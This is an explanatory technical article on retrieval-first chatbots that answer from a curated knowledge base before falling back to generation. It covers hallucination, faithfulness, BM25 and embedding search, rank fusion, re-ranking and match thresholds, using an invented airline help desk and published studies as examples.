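# Keeping chatbot answers faithful to a curated knowledge base: retrieval first, generation as fallback

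## How a retrieval-first system answers a question

A retrieval-first system answers questions by searching a store of approved answers before it lets a language model write anything. It suits work where the same questions recur and a wrong answer does harm, such as customer service or health information. The store is curated, which means that named people have checked and approved every item in it. Each item, called an entry, usually contains a question, the approved answer, its source and the conditions under which the answer applies. When no entry matches, the system uses its fallback, which may be to generate an answer, refuse, ask the user a question or pass the user to a person.

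An invented airline's help desk has 400 entries. One covers changing a flight "within 24 hours of booking", which is free on the website if departure is still more than 24 hours away. Another covers changing a flight "within 24 hours of departure", which costs 90 euros and is possible only at the airport desk. The two questions share nearly all their words, and a passenger who asks the second but gets the answer to the first will turn up expecting to pay nothing.

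### Why a language model can state things no source supports

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text which pieces of text tend to follow others. To write an answer, it computes a probability for every possible next fragment of a word, picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. It does not look anything up. The likely continuation is usually true if the training text repeated the fact many times, but if the fact appeared once or never, some continuation still gets a high probability and reads just as fluently.

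In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, none of them in autumn, when Kalai was born. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

Part of Kalai and colleagues' explanation is statistical. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one person's from everybody else's. They proved that a well-calibrated model that has only been pretrained will get such facts wrong at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of them that appear exactly once in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least about a fifth wrong. An airline's change fee is a similar kind of fact, because a model cannot work out from other airlines'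 fees that this one charges 90 euros.

The rest of the explanation is how developers grade models afterwards. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so guessing always gives a higher average score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

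### Faithfulness and factual accuracy

An answer is faithful if the source the system worked from supports everything the answer asserts. It is factually accurate if those assertions are true, whatever the source contains. Faithfulness is also called factual consistency or groundedness, though usage varies. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that some researchers treat the source itself as the "fact", which makes faithfulness and factual accuracy the same property. The survey distinguishes the two, following *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), in which people judged them separately in machine-written summaries of news articles.

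Since the properties are independent, four combinations can occur. Suppose a passenger whose flight leaves in 20 hours asks what a change costs.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **The entry supports it** | "A change costs 90 euros at the airport desk." The entry gives this fee, and the airline charges it. | The same sentence a month later. The airline has raised the fee to 120 euros, and nobody has corrected the entry. |
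| **The entry does not support it** | "The airport desk opens at 4 a.m." It does, but no entry mentions opening hours. | "Students do not pay the fee." No entry mentions such a waiver, and none exists. |

If an entry in the knowledge base is wrong, a faithful answer will repeat the error, and a program that compares the answer with the entry won't detect it. Careful curation makes such errors rarer but doesn't eliminate them. *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that "even trusted publishers make mistakes". If a fee changes, for example, somebody has to notice and correct the entry.

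Opinions differ more about true statements that no source supports, which Maynez and colleagues call factual hallucinations. In one of their examples, a model summarising an article about the contest for mayor of London correctly gave the year of the election as 2016, which the article did not mention. But the same one-sentence summary also called the candidate Zac Goldsmith "Zac Goldwin" and had him seeking the wrong party's nomination. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept true additions in summaries, where background knowledge can help the reader, though they noted that the field had no consensus on this.

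The case for tolerating such additions is weaker for a help desk. The opening hours and the student waiver both come from the model's training, and when the system sends the answer, it has no entry it can use to tell them apart. In the 2020 study, more than 90% of the material that models added from outside the article was wrong. Those models were small, so the figure should not be applied to current ones, but good additions are hard to tell from bad ones whatever the error rate.

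### One question and four routes

Suppose a passenger types, "My flight leaves tomorrow morning, can I still change it?" The system first searches the knowledge base. In most current designs, it turns the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. It then uses cosine similarity to find the entry whose embedding is closest in direction to the question's. The search produces the closest entry and its similarity score.

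The system then decides whether an entry matches the question. In the simplest form, it compares the entry's score with a threshold, the lowest score at which it accepts a match. Accepting the booking entry for this passenger would be a false match, because the entry mentions flight changes and 24 hours but its answer does not fit the question. Rejecting the departure entry, which does answer the question, would be a missed match. A match is valid only if the stored answer is correct and complete for what this user asked, and a similarity score does not measure that directly.

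Sometimes the question is ambiguous. "Can I change my flight within 24 hours?" could refer to either rule. Kalai and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a user who asks about phones and means land lines. In such cases, nobody can judge the answer without knowing what the user meant.

After deciding whether an entry matches the question, the system responds in one of four ways. If it has accepted an entry, it returns the entry word for word or has a model rewrite it. If it has not, it generates an answer or refuses.

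Returning the entry word for word prevents fabrication at answer time, because no model composes the answer. Kalai and colleagues make this point theoretically: a database of questions and answers that otherwise outputs "I don't know" would not hallucinate, so question-answering machines can avoid hallucination. Errors can still come from an entry that was wrong from the start or has become outdated, or from matching a question to the wrong entry. A false match can be especially hard to spot here. For example, the passenger who flies tomorrow reads that changes are free within 24 hours of booking. That sentence is true, a member of staff approved it, and it would pass a check against its entry, but it is the wrong answer to the passenger's question.

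Retrieval systems returned false matches long before they were combined with language models. In *Natural Language Processing in the FAQ Finder System* (1997), Burke, Hammond and colleagues described a program that searched files of frequently asked questions and returned only existing answers. They tested it on 241 real user questions, 103 of which had no answer in the files. At its best, the program found the right answer for about two thirds of the questions that had one. But at any setting that kept this figure reasonably high, it "confidently returns garbage" for most of the questions that had none. Raising the threshold for a match removed some of the wrong answers but also some of the right ones.

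A rewritten entry can fit the passenger's situation better. The model receives the question and the entry and might open with "Since your flight leaves tomorrow, you will need to go to the airport desk". *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) covers Ana, a mental health chatbot that rephrases expert-checked content in this way. Every error that can occur when the entry is returned word for word can also occur when it is rewritten, and rewriting can introduce new ones. For example, the model may drop the condition that departure must be more than 24 hours away, so that a free change appears to be open to everyone who booked today.

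Maynez and colleagues distinguish two ways rewritten text departs from its source. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material in the source. For example, one summary called Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London, though the article named him as a likely rival candidate. An extrinsic hallucination adds material from outside the source, as the student waiver does. The intrinsic kind may be harder for a hurried reader to catch, because every name and number in the answer also appears in the entry.

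Fallback generation leaves the most room for fabrication, because the model may work from whatever related passages the search found, or from the question alone. Among the reviewed chatbots, the generative version of Woebot uses this route only for gaps in its curated library. Supplying passages helps, but Kalai and colleagues caution that a model tuned on tests that reward guessing may still guess when the search finds nothing decisive. This route also receives the questions that the airline's staff did not foresee, many of which the model's training text probably covers thinly as well. If the search misses a match, the model composes its own answer even though the store holds an approved one.

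A properly worded refusal gives the passenger no false information about the rules, because it gives none at all. TeaBot, another of the chatbots in the review by Olisaeloka and colleagues, abstains when its confidence is low. A model left free to phrase its own refusals can easily produce "The airline does not offer that", which is a claim about the airline and may be false, instead of "I have no approved answer to that", which is true. A fixed, approved text avoids this problem. But when the system refuses after a missed match, a passenger with 20 hours to go leaves without an answer that the help desk had.

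### The difference from ordinary RAG

Most readers who have used a chatbot backed by a document store have used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which gives a language model retrieved text and asks it to write its answer from that text. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and trained a search component to fetch a handful for each question. A language model then received the question and the passages together and wrote the answer. Replacing the passages updated what the system could answer without new training, which is still one of the method's main attractions.

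In RAG, the retrieved text influences the answer but does not determine it. Lewis and colleagues report that when none of the retrieved passages contained the correct answer, their system still got 11.8% of those questions right on Natural Questions, a standard test set. A system that can only copy from its passages would have scored zero. They count this as an advantage, which it is for a general quiz. At a help desk, it would mean that the model was drawing on its training or piecing together an answer from clues, and that the user had no sign of it.

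In ordinary RAG, a model writes every answer, even when staff have already approved an answer to the question. A retrieval-first system branches before it reaches the model, and one branch returns the approved answer unchanged.

Systems that choose between returning a stored answer and generating one are older than RAG. FAQ Finder could only retrieve answers. *AliMe Chat* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2017) added generation for small talk on Alibaba's shopping service. The program fetched ten stored answers, scored them and returned the best one if its score reached a threshold. Otherwise it generated a reply. Of 600 test questions, 535 got a stored answer. Graders accepted 60% of the replies, against 56% when the program used stored answers alone. A higher threshold would have sent more questions to generation and scored slightly better still, but Qiu and colleagues kept the lower one because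 generated replies were hard to control. Their stored answers came from some nine million exchanges in customer service logs rather than a curated knowledge base. Some more recent systems use RAG itself as the fallback. *HybridRAG* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) does this with a store of answers that a language model wrote in advance.

Whether trying retrieval first reduces errors depends on how often retrieval and the fallback model each go wrong. Suppose the help desk receives 1,000 questions and answers 700 of them with an entry quoted word for word, so its coverage, the share of questions answered from the store, is 70%. If 3% of those 700 are false matches, 21 passengers get a wrong answer. If the model errs on 10% of the remaining 300, that adds 30, for a total of 51. An ordinary RAG system that erred on 5% of all questions would do about as well, with 50 errors. Leaving outdated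 entries aside, the error rate is c × m + (1 − c) × g, where c is the coverage, m the share of false matches among the answers from the store and g the error rate of the fallback. Lowering the match threshold raises c and usually m.

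## Preparing the store and finding the closest entry

A search can only return entries that exist, and it can only tell them apart by their text. Some wrong answers that look like search failures therefore come from missing or unclear entries, which staff can often fix without changing any software.

### What an entry should hold

A question and an answer are enough to make a retrieval-first system run. The other fields are there to prevent particular errors. The airline's entry on late changes might look like this:

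| Field | Example | Error it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Phrasings | "Can I change my flight within 24 hours of departure?" "I fly tomorrow, can I still rebook?" | The search misses the entry because the passenger uses other words. |
| Answer | "A change costs 90 euros. You can make it only at the airport desk." | A model has to compose the rule itself. |
| Source | Fare rules, section 7, January edition | Nobody can check the answer, or tell which entries to correct when section 7 changes. |
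| Scope conditions | Departure is less than 24 hours away. | A passenger gets a correct rule that applies to somebody else. |
| Owner | Head of ticketing | The fee rises and everyone assumes that a colleague will update the entry. |
| Expiry date | 31 January | The entry goes on quoting the old fee indefinitely. |

The scope conditions are the most useful part for distinguishing the airline's two 24-hour rules. The answer should include them because the passenger needs to read them, but they also need their own field so that a program can use them. *CHSR-RRF* (2026), a paper on retrieval for education, uses a fixed filter to remove documents outside the learner's curriculum before the search ranks the rest. The airline could do the same for passengers who have logged in. If someone booked three weeks ago, the program would remove the entry on changes within 24 hours of booking, however similar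 its wording is to the question. A filter using wrong data could remove the right entry, and no later step could restore it. If the booking or flight time is missing, the system should keep both entries.

Entries in working systems often have fewer fields. *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026) describes entries with a question, an answer, the institution the answer came from and a score for how authoritative it is. The institution matters because one university's deadline may be wrong for another. None of the four fields records when the answer stops being true.

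### Contradictory, outdated and machine-drafted entries

Two departments may answer the same question differently, or somebody may add a new rule and leave the old one in place. The search then returns whichever entry scores higher, so two passengers who word the same question differently can get different approved answers. Sometimes the entries conflict only because their conditions are missing. At the airline, "changes are free" and "changes cost 90 euros" are both true once each entry includes the 24-hour period it applies to.

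It is sensible to run every new question through the search before approving it, and to show the approver the closest existing entries. A person should decide what to do with them, because a high similarity score can mean either a duplicate or a contradiction. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a filter from LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. The filter discards a document as redundant if its cosine similarity to another reaches 0.95. In Frias's tests, it dropped the contradicting document 20% to 90% of the time.

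Outdated entries cause a similar problem, because an old version of a rule usually resembles the current one. *TimelyRAG* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy that allows refunds within 30 days of purchase until an amendment shortens the period to 14. Similarity search has little basis for choosing between the two versions. Always choosing the newest one does not work either, because a rule may enter the store before it takes effect, and an old rule may still apply to some people, such as students who enrolled before the graduation requirements changed. Each entry therefore needs the dates between which its answer holds, as well as the date it was added.

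Nam and colleagues use such dates to reorder the search results. Their method does not penalize a document if the date the question is about falls within its period of validity. Otherwise, the penalty grows with the time between that date and the period. On a synthetic collection of Korean laws, university rules, company policies and terms of service, this improved a standard measure of ranking quality by up to 28.6%. A small curated store can exclude entries that do not apply on the date in question, instead of only ranking them lower.

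An expiry date also protects against changes that nobody has noticed, because once it passes, the system stops using the entry until its owner approves it again. But a correct entry can lapse while its owner is on holiday, so owners need a reminder well beforehand. *Triggered urn models for frequently asked questions (FAQ)* (2026) describes the rest of the usual upkeep: a team adds an entry when a new question comes in, removes repeated questions and revises answers after further research. The team can look for missing entries among the questions that went to the fallback.

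Language models can speed up writing the store's entries. In an early example, described in *Domain-specific Embeddings for Question-Answering Systems* (2024), Martin, Pande and colleagues built a chatbot for young Nigerians living with HIV. Twenty-three user representatives proposed questions, HIV counsellors added ones their clients often asked, and the project's experts wrote answers. For the final set, ChatGPT drafted questions and answers, which Nigerian health experts revised and adapted to local circumstances. The store grew to more than 400 questions on 15 topics, with variants in English and Nigerian Pidgin.

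The experts' review distinguishes such a store from a machine-written one like HybridRAG's. Martin and colleagues do not report how many errors the experts found in the drafts, so we cannot judge from their study how thorough a review has to be. At a minimum, the approver should compare each draft with the source, because a fluent draft can seem right to someone who reads only the draft. Phrasings drafted by a model need the same check. If the model shortens "within 24 hours of departure" to "within 24 hours", the departure entry will start to match questions about recent bookings.

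### Matching words

The older way to search a store is to compare words. The standard formula, BM25, scores each entry by the words it shares with the question. *Semantic Candidate-Job Matching* (2026) summarises the score as depending on how often each shared word occurs in the entry and how rare it is in the collection, with a correction for the entry's length. The correction keeps long entries from ranking higher merely because they contain more words. "Flight" occurs in most of the airline's entries, so matching it adds less to the score than matching the rarer "departure".

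BM25 needs no training, and anyone can see why it ranked an entry first. It is also fast. *The Fusion Tax* (Chauhan and Agarwal, 2026) measured typical search times of 1.1 to 4.3 milliseconds on an ordinary computer, in collections of up to 523,000 texts. Word matching is good at finding names, dates and technical terms. Searches by embedding alone often miss these, according to *Cognis* (2026).

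BM25 can miss the right entry when people use different words for the same thing. "My flight leaves tomorrow morning, can I still change it?" contains neither "departure" nor "24 hours". If the entry has no similar phrasing, BM25 has no basis for ranking it above the one about recent bookings.

### Matching embeddings

An embedding usually contains several hundred or a few thousand numbers. Developers train the embedding model on pairs of related texts, so that a question about a flight that "leaves tomorrow" can end up close to one about "departure". The model encodes the question and the entry separately, so the system can compute the embeddings of all its entries in advance. When a question arrives, the system only has to encode it and compare the result with the stored embeddings.

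For a question q and an entry e, cosine similarity is

cos(q, e) = (q · e) / (|q| × |e|)

The upper part is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions. The lower part multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses embeddings of only three numbers. If the question is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and one entry is (0.8, 0.6, 0), the dot product is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. Both lists have length 1, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so the similarity is also 0.96. A second entry, (0, 0.6, 0.8), also has length 1, but its dot product with the question is 0 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.48. Its similarity is therefore 0.48, and the system ranks the first entry above it.

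Whether 0.96 is high depends on the model. Training gives each model its own range of scores, and some models score even unrelated texts highly. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared six models on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, with the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Pairs that scored about 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 with one model and 0.189 with another. A threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of all pairs with one model and 84.5% with another, while people rated 24.5% of the pairs 0.8 or higher.

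The six models ranked the pairs about equally well, so their scores differed mostly in scale. Tacheny fitted a curve for each model that converts its scores to the human rating scale without changing their order. Before the correction, 29.0% to 73.4% of the pairs that scored at least 0.8 had human ratings that high, depending on the model. Afterwards, the range was 78.9% to 85.9%. A team that changes its embedding model therefore has to embed the whole store again and reconsider every decision that depends on a score. The correction makes scores comparable, but they still measure only how similar two sentences are.

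Encoding a store of this size takes little computing time. In Chauhan and Agarwal's tests, a small model encoded most questions in 5 to 7 milliseconds, and it processed short stored questions at 784 per second without a graphics processor. The airline's 400 entries would take about a second, even with a few phrasings each.

### Differences that embeddings miss

Embeddings are good at matching differently worded versions of the same question, but much worse at distinguishing questions when a single word changes the meaning, as in the airline's pair. If the departure entry had only the phrasing "Late rebooking at the airport", a question about changes "within 24 hours of departure" would share far more words with the booking entry than with the right one.

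*Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) tested this kind of conflict. For each of 8,327 short texts, a language model wrote a rewrite that kept all the facts in a different style, and a near-copy with one alteration, such as a different name or number or a reversed condition. A small embedding model placed the near-copy closer to the original than the rewrite in 99.58% of cases. The rewrites were on average about five times as long as the originals, which made the test harder, but near-copies also scored higher on average in the quarter of cases where the rewrites had grown least. Training the model on such examples raised its accuracy from 0.42% to only 29.37%.

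Negation is the best-studied case. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of documents that differ only in a negation, with one question for each document. A model gets credit only if it ranks the right document first for both questions, so guessing would score 25%. OpenAI's larger embedding model scored 22.6%, and the best embedding model tested scored 39%. A simple word-matching method related to BM25 scored 2%, because it nearly always ranked the same document first for both questions. Training an embedding model on examples of negation raised its score to about 50%, but the improvement did not carry over to a different negation test, and the model became worse at ordinary searches.

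*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) shows how little a negation can affect similarity. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about funding gave a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the sentences gave 0.98. Frias reports a more worrying example from a working system that checks whether a rewritten instruction keeps its meaning. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" gave a similarity of 0.9608, higher than for some faithful rewrites. The system let through all 56 harmful changes in the test. It did worst on changed quantities and on "must" weakened to "should".

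Embeddings also handle numbers poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested thirteen embedding models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the figure, such as 20% and 5%. The models picked the right answer 54% of the time on average, against 50% for guessing. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) found similar problems with distances, weights, volumes and times in 24 models. The two models it examined most closely placed 2.5 metres closer to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres, apparently because the numbers look alike. Models with a stronger general reputation were not clearly better. If a limit is stored in a scope field, a program can reliably check that 20 hours is less than 24, and the system should not rely on an embedding for that.

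Dates cause problems both because they contain numbers and because entries become outdated. *TEMPS* (2026) describes searches that find the right topic but return documents from the wrong time. Names can cause similar errors. In one of Adeola's examples, the near-copy of a story differs from the original only in naming a different mobile game.

Embeddings do appear to capture some of these differences. When Frias built pairs in which reversals and faithful paraphrases shared equally many words with the original, the two best models gave the paraphrase the higher score 79% to 90% of the time, though the test had only ten pairs of each kind. In ordinary writing, a reversal changes a word or two while a paraphrase changes nearly all of them, so the difference in wording affects the score more than the difference in meaning. This is a good reason to store several phrasings of each question. If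 the departure entry also contains "I fly tomorrow, can I still rebook?", a wrong entry is less likely to match the user's wording more closely than the right one.

### Combining the two rankings

Word matching and embeddings fail on different questions, so many systems run both and merge the results, most commonly with reciprocal rank fusion. An entry in position r of a ranking receives 1/(60 + r) points, and the system adds the entry's points from both rankings. Because this method uses only positions, it doesn't matter that BM25 scores and cosine similarities are on different scales.

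Ignoring the scores also loses information. Suppose BM25 ranks the departure entry far ahead of the booking entry, while the embeddings rank the booking entry slightly ahead. Each entry ranks first once and second once, so they tie at 1/61 + 1/62, or about 0.033. A weighted average can take the margins into account. The system rescales the scores in each ranking to run from 0 to 1 and might give the embeddings a weight of 0.7 and BM25 a weight of 0.3. If the departure entry has 0.98 from the embeddings and 1 from BM25, it scores 0.986. The booking entry, with 1 and 0.6, scores 0.88.

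Chauhan and Agarwal compared these methods on seven collections. The one most like a curated store comes from Quora, a question-and-answer website, where the task is to find earlier versions of the same question. They scored each method from 0 to 1, giving more credit for relevant results nearer the top of the first ten. BM25 scored 0.789 and embeddings alone 0.888. Reciprocal rank fusion scored lower than embeddings alone, at 0.870, and the weighted average scored highest, at 0.900. Compared with embeddings alone, the weighted average improved the ranking for 12.4% of questions but made it worse for 8.2%.

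Rank fusion did far better on a collection of biomedical articles, where BM25 and embeddings were about equally good. BM25 scored 0.656 alone, embeddings scored 0.666, and the two together scored 0.801. In *CeQe* (2026), rank fusion placed on average about 4.3% more of the relevant documents in the first hundred than embeddings alone, and about 10% more than BM25 alone. A system that returns a single entry gains little from this unless a later step moves the right entry to the top. Merging takes almost no time, so the choice depends on which method ranks the right entry first on the store's own questions.

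### Reading question and entry together

That later step is usually a re-ranker, a model that receives the question and one entry together and scores how well they fit. An embedding model summarises each entry before the question is asked, while a re-ranker can compare "leaves tomorrow" directly with "within 24 hours of departure". Re-rankers help most with differences that embeddings miss. On van den Elsen and colleagues' negation test, the best re-ranker of this kind scored 65.2%, against 39% for the best embedding model. OpenAI's o3-mini, a general language model that received both documents and ranked them, reached 77.3%, and people reportedly score 100%.

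*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) adds a mathematical argument for re-ranking. With embeddings of a given length, some combinations of documents can never be the top results together, whatever the question. Re-rankers do not have this limit. The limit should matter less where each question needs only one entry.

Re-ranking is slow because the system cannot prepare anything in advance and has to run the model once for every candidate, so it re-ranks only the best results of the faster search. Scoring 30 candidates took about 1.6 seconds on Chauhan and Agarwal's computer. *CeQe* reports that, on a data-centre processor, a small re-ranker took 43.5 milliseconds for 128 passages and a larger one took 409.6.

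Re-ranking does not always improve the order. On a sample of the Quora questions, it barely changed the embedding ranking's score, from 0.891 to 0.893, and lowered the weighted average's score from 0.901 to 0.893. A re-ranker trained on web searches may rank a store's questions poorly. A team should test it on its own entries, including pairs like the airline's, before accepting the delay.

### Stored questions or stored answers

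In *Effective FAQ Retrieval and Question Matching With Unsupervised Knowledge Injection*, Tseng, Lo and colleagues (2020) distinguish between comparing the user's question with stored questions and comparing it with stored answers. A system can also do both. Stored questions usually work better because they resemble what users type. *Match$^2$* (2020) notes that answers are often long and cover matters that the question did not raise.

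In *DoQA* (2020), searching stored questions ranked a relevant one first 94% of the time, compared with 54% for searching stored answers. The 94% is inflated because the people who wrote the test questions could see the stored ones and often changed them only slightly. Searching the answers can still help. For example, a passenger might ask "Why do I have to pay 90 euros?" when the fee appears in the airline's answer but in none of the entry's questions. The college admissions assistant embeds both the question and the answer for each entry.

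The HIV chatbot shows how results can drop with real users. Martin and colleagues matched users' questions with stored ones and returned the experts' answer unchanged. In tests, their chosen model ranked the right answer first 89.5% of the time on average, but a language model wrote the new test questions. Users then tried 126 questions and reported that the chatbot had understood 75% of them. The two figures measure different things, and nearly half of the failures came from five people, whose questions may have been unclear or outside the store's topics. To catch wrong matches, the chatbot could show up to ten stored questions one at a time and ask whether each was what the user meant.

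The review site Yelp also chose short texts for the customer-support chatbot it described in May 2026. The chatbot searches about 370 help articles by their titles, summaries and main headings, along with some questions and replies from an older chatbot. Each of these texts has its own embedding. The engineers had found that embedding whole articles made specific topics harder to match. For example, a search for "reset password" matches poorly with a 500-word article on account management that mentions it once. The right article was among the first five results for about 94% of test questions. A daily job collects revised articles, and the system embeds them again when it loads them.

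Yelp's chatbot uses ordinary RAG: a language model writes the answer from up to five articles. It can still use the right article if it ranks fourth, while a system that returns one entry word for word needs the right entry to rank first. For questions about cancellations and reviews, where Yelp sees a high legal or financial risk, the chatbot shows a fixed text.

*Marcel* (Trienes, Derzhanskaia and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot for applicants to a master's programme at Marburg University in Germany. The researchers worked with university staff to write 36 common questions and linked each to the web pages that answer it. The search finds the curated question closest to the user's, moves its linked pages up the ranking, and merges that ranking with BM25's by reciprocal rank fusion. A language model then writes every answer from the top five pages. Staff control which pages go to the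 model without having to maintain the answers themselves. Trienes and colleagues contrast this with URAG, another university chatbot, which returns a stored answer if the question is similar enough.

They tested the search on 76 answerable questions from students' emails to the university. The main measure, mean reciprocal rank, is the average of a score given to each question: 1 if the first relevant page is ranked first, 1/2 if it is ranked second, and so on. The other columns show the share of relevant pages ranked first or in the top five.

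| Search method | Mean reciprocal rank | Found in first place | Found in first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 alone | 0.26 | 9% | 37% |
| BM25 and embeddings of the pages | 0.40 | 21% | 50% |
| BM25 and curated questions | 0.70 | 57% | 77% |
| BM25 and curated questions, then re-ranking | 0.48 | 34% | 49% |

With the same small embedding model, matching pages scored 0.31 and matching curated questions scored 0.70, so the choice of model does not explain the gain. Another method, which had a large language model draft imaginary pages that might answer the question and then searched with those, scored 0.44. It took 21 seconds per question, compared with 0.05 seconds for matching curated questions. Nearly all the improvement was at the top of the list, since most methods found about 80% of the relevant pages in the first fifty results. The test was small, and staff at the university that received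 the emails had helped write the curated questions, so another organisation might gain less.

Better search also helped one of the models decline unanswerable questions. The model declined 68% of them when it received Marcel's search results, and 93% when the researchers replaced the search with a perfect one.

Marcel then ran for nine weeks and served 92 users. Many left out information the search needed. Applicants who came from a programme's page asked "When is the deadline for application?" without naming the programme, and follow-up questions often made sense only with the previous message. Trienes and colleagues suggest rewriting such questions before the search so that each can be understood on its own.

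## Deciding whether the closest entry answers the question

A search always returns a closest entry, even when a passenger asks the help desk something that none of its 400 entries covers. The system therefore has to decide whether to accept that entry. Most systems compare the entry's similarity score with a threshold, and some add further checks.

Much of the research on this decision concerns semantic caches, which store a language model's answers and reuse them for similar questions to avoid running the model again. Nobody has approved these answers, but the cache, like a retrieval-first system, must decide whether a stored answer fits the new question.

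### What makes a match valid

Whether a match is valid depends on the stored answer, while a similarity score usually compares only two questions. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, make the difference precise. For a stored question k and a new question q, ValidHit(k, q) equals 1 if the answer stored for k fully satisfies q, including its constraints and instructions, and 0 otherwise. With a threshold τ, each entry then has two sets of questions:

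V = {q : ValidHit(k, q) = 1}

A = {q : cos(k, q) ≥ τ}

V contains the questions that the entry's answer fits, and A contains the questions similar enough for the system to accept. Ideally the two sets would be identical. A question in A but not in V is a false match, and a question in V but not in A is a missed match.

A match can be invalid even when the two questions mean exactly the same thing, because the stored answer may be wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' example, both questions ask for the tallest mountain in the Alps, but the stored answer is the Matterhorn, which is lower than Mont Blanc. An outdated fee in the airline's store would have the same effect. A match is also invalid if the answer is incomplete. If a passenger asks "Can I still change tomorrow's flight, and can I bring my dog?", the departure entry answers only half the question.

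### Why a threshold cannot guarantee a valid match

Suppose the airline's booking entry has the question "Can I change my flight within 24 hours of booking?" One passenger asks, "I bought a ticket for next month this morning, can I still pick another day?" The entry answers this question, which scores 0.84. Another passenger asks, "Can I change my flight within 24 hours of departure?" This question scores 0.96 but needs a different answer. If the store has no departure entry, or has one worded very differently, the booking entry will be the closest to both questions. A threshold of 0.84 or lower admits both. A threshold between the two scores is worse, because it rejects the first question, which the entry answers, and still admits the second.

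Zhang and colleagues state that if an invalid question scores at least as high as a valid one, every threshold that admits the valid question also admits the invalid one. They consider such pairs common, because an added condition can change the required answer while barely changing the embedding. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (Chakraborty, Nath and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a shopping program. A semantic cache received an instruction to buy 12 AAA batteries from Amazon, then one to buy a USB-C cable. It treated the two as similar and returned the steps for buying batteries.

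How well a similarity score separates correct matches from wrong ones depends on the questions. *vCache* (Schroeder, Desai and colleagues, 2025) measured similarity on 45,000 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a product description belongs under books or clothing. The average similarity was 0.84 when the stored answer was correct and 0.85 when it was wrong, so the score was almost useless. On a set of chatbot questions, however, the share of correct matches rose steeply with similarity. A help desk's questions are probably more like the second set, although pairs like the airline's two 24-hour rules will still cause errors.

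A better formula than cosine similarity would not remove the problem, because an embedding is a compressed version of a text and may have lost the detail that matters. Zhang and colleagues express this with a standard result from information theory:

I(Y; Z) = I(Y; X) − I(Y; X | Z)

Here Y is whether the match is valid, X is the full text of both questions and the stored answer, and Z is the pair of embeddings. I(Y; X) is the information the text provides about validity. The last term is the information the text adds once the embeddings are known. Whenever that term is above zero, a rule that uses only the embeddings has less information about validity than one that uses the text.

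### HybridRAG at two thresholds

HybridRAG, the system with a machine-written store, shows how strongly a threshold can affect coverage. Kim and colleagues started with 1,261 PDFs containing 8,561 pages of textbooks, laws, financial reports, newspapers and other documents. Software extracted the text, and a language model described the tables and figures. GPT-4o mini then wrote about 130,000 questions and answers from the text and descriptions.

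When a user asks a question, HybridRAG finds the three stored questions with the closest embeddings. If the best score is above the threshold, it returns that question's answer unchanged. Otherwise, it gives the passages behind all three question-answer pairs to a small language model, which writes an answer.

Kim and colleagues tested the system on 8,498 questions with reference answers. At a threshold of 0.9, the system answered 13% of the questions with stored answers. At 0.7, it did so for 80%, and responses were faster on average but worse. The table compares HybridRAG with ordinary RAG for each of the two small models used to write answers.

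| Model | System | F1 | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Ordinary RAG | 23.25 | 1.685 seconds |
| Llama 3.2 | HybridRAG | 24.36 | 0.931 seconds |
| Qwen 2.5 | Ordinary RAG | 15.33 | 0.402 seconds |
| Qwen 2.5 | HybridRAG | 19.42 | 0.377 seconds |

Results varied widely by type of document. With Llama, about 70% of the time saved came from newspapers, where the average time fell from 5.0 to 1.3 seconds. HybridRAG's F1 was lower than ordinary RAG's on academic papers, laws and manuals. HybridRAG also had descriptions of tables and figures that ordinary RAG lacked. A simplified version without these descriptions scored 23.60 with Llama and 18.78 with Qwen, so the stored questions and answers account for most of Qwen's improvement but little of Llama's.

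F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. It combines precision, the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer is "90 euros". The correct answer "A change costs 90 euros at the airport desk" contains both words among its nine, so its precision is 2/9, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 36 out of 100. The wrong answer "120 euros" has a precision and recall of 1/2, so its F1 is 50. Kim and colleagues also used ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of shared words, and BERTScore, which compares embeddings. None of these three metrics compares an answer with its source passage, so they do not measure faithfulness.

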